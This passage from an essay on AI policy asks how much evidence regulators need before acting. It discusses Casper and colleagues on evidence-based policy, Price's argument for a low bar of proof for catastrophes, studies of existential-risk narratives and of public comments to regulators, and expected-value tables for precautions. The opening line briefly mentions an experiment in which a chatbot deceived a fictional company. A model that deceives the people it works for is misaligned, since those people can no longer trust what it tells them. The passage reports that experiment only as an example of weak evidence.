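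As a result, evidence that real drivers paid more gets the same grade as an experiment in which a chatbot deceived a fictional company. A version of the grading system for system-level harm would need a fourth score for how well a study established what would have happened otherwise.

### What very high standards miss

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published an account of what went wrong with its Bing chatbot. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented harm until it happens. A policy based only on existing evidence would therefore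 neglect some risks, and many system-level harms are both new and hard to measure.

Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research as a way to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Tobacco is a weaker precedent for acting on thin evidence than it seems. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. By then the evidence was strong and the companies were denying it, so the case shows the danger of ignoring good evidence. Global warming and the ozone hole are closer parallels, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. But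 the danger turned out to be real in all three cases, and learning how often early warnings deserve action would also require counting the false alarms.

The most useful distinction in the argument is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Some companies fear that the information would lead to stricter rules.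 Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is supposed to persuade policymakers, and that the information would lead to stricter rules only if it did so.

Their list is mostly for AI developers, but the organisations that use AI hold much of the evidence about system-level harm. For example, a tax office holds the record of how often its officials overrule a system. The same reasoning supports reporting duties for these organisations.

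### What low standards let in

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Nelson, argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. Those undisclosed ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because a duty to report is not a highly committal policy.

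Low standards of evidence favour dramatic claims, since a large enough imagined loss can make up for missing evidence. The philosopher Huw Price defends part of this reasoning in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms check many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one does more harm than a false alarm. Criminal courts require strong evidence before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

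Price argues that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, in reply to the objection that anyone could demand attention by inventing a bigger disaster. He suggests one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting exercise gave a median estimate of 0.12%, which is 12,000 times that limit. The risk therefore deserves attention by his principle, but the principle does not show which measures would reduce it or what they are worth.

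Critics also say that talk of future disasters draws attention away from documented harms and helps companies. In a 2023 editorial that Price criticises, *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, while others read about immediate harms, read about benefits or read nothing.

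The items about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In one experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in a larger experiment.

This is good evidence about ordinary readers, at least in the short term, but weak evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding and regulators' attention remain open. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them, whatever the public thinks. As for companies, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that executives in many industries resist regulation, so when AI executives resist it, talk of existential risk need not be the cause.

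Some measures avoid the conflict because they would help now as well as later. If the Dutch tax office had been required to explain each stopped payment and offer a quick appeal to someone with the power to reverse it, many parents would have suffered less. The same requirements would help officials keep control of decisions they delegate to AI. A measure that is useful only in a speculative future needs stronger evidence about that future.

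### Who brings the evidence to regulators

Each side in this dispute thinks the other's standard suits the companies. Who is right depends partly on what companies tell regulators. American federal agencies generally have to invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them. Companies could use this process to overwhelm an agency with technical material, a tactic scholars call information capture.

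Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, November 2026). They removed short comments, near-duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664 of 13,698 comments, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of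 them made 55% of the self-citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. Their data fit that conclusion, but citation counts are a weak measure of influence. They did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether agencies changed any rules in response. They also left out supplementary reports, where a company might put much of its technical evidence. Companies can also exert influence in other ways, such as lobbying. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state committees, found that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees, which hardly considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI.

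The comments that Tran and colleagues discarded may be the most important ones for system-level harm. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. A parent who had lost her childcare allowance might well have written one page and cited nothing, so an agency that judged comments by their citations would overlook her comment.

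### Matching the standard to the decision

How much evidence a decision needs depends on what a mistake would cost and how easily someone could undo it. The standards below are suggestions, with a benefits office as the example:

| Decision | Cost if the fear is mistaken | Evidence that could justify it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Mostly paperwork | A credible mechanism and too little data to check it | The office publishes how often officials overrule its AI system |
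| Access for researchers | Staff time and some risk to privacy | The same, plus a question that access could answer | Auditors may plant errors and inspect appeals |
| Reversible limit | Slower decisions for a time | Field evidence of harm, or several independent sources that agree | For two years, officials decide every refusal without AI |
| Ban | All the benefits of the system, perhaps permanently | Strong evidence of serious harm, and signs that milder measures fail | The office may never use AI to stop a family's income |

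An exploratory simulation could justify the first row but not the last. Reports also need independent checks, because an organisation that writes its own can leave out whatever looks bad. Tobacco companies, for example, had research confirming the dangers of smoking while they publicly stressed uncertainty about them.

A reversible limit should have an end date and a stated test for renewing it. Otherwise it may become entrenched, a risk Bengio and colleagues warn about. If the harm would be hard to reverse, a government has reason to impose the limit even when the evidence is weaker.

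The burden of proof can also fall on whoever wants to use AI. *Regulating AI* describes scholars who ask what evidence of benefits justifies the spread of AI. Requiring such evidence for every use would block many harmless ones, but the requirement is reasonable where a family could lose its home because of a mistake.

### A 2% chance of losing 1,000

If a new use of AI has a 2% chance of causing a loss of €1 billion, the expected loss is €20 million. A measure that halves the chance saves €10 million on average, so it is worth paying up to that much for it. If the measure removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worth at most €2 million. Evidence about whether a measure works therefore matters as much as evidence about the harm. A society may reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a loss it could not recover from, as people do when they buy insurance.

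The 2% may be wrong. Price recounts that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster. For a loss of 1,000, halving the risk would be worth 0.005 by the managers' figure and 5 by the engineers'. Someone who gave both figures equal weight should use their average, about 0.5%, so halving the risk would be worth 2.5. Even modest doubt about a very low estimate can make a precaution much more valuable.

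Doubt about the true risk does not always change the answer. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the average is still 2% and the measure is still worth 10. But doubt can make it worthwhile to find out more before paying. Suppose the measure costs 15, and there is a 75% chance that the true risk is 0.5% and a 25% chance that it is 6.5%, which again averages 2%.

| | If the risk is 0.5% | If the risk is 6.5% | Average |
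|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from the measure | 2.5 | 32.5 | 10 |
| Net gain from acting now | −12.5 | 17.5 | −5 |
| Net gain from acting only if a study finds the higher risk | 0 | 17.5 | about 4.4 |

Acting now would lose 5 on average, so the measure is not yet justified. But a study that revealed the true risk would be worth up to 4.4, so a reporting duty that cost 1 and settled the question would be worthwhile. This is the reasoning behind the evidence-producing rules that Casper and colleagues want. Real studies seldom settle a question, so they are worth less.

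People who cannot agree on the 75% and 25% figures can still compare a measure's cost with the two ends of the range, 2.5 and 32.5. A measure that costs 2 is worthwhile at either risk, and one that costs 40 is worthwhile at neither. The choice depends on which risk is true only if the cost falls between the two ends.

Waiting for the study can also make the measure less effective. Suppose the office loses so many experienced staff before the study ends that the measure would remove only a quarter of the risk instead of half. At the higher risk, the measure would then save 16.25 and cost 15, so the study would be worth only about 0.3. The reporting duty would no longer be worth its cost of 1, because it started too late.
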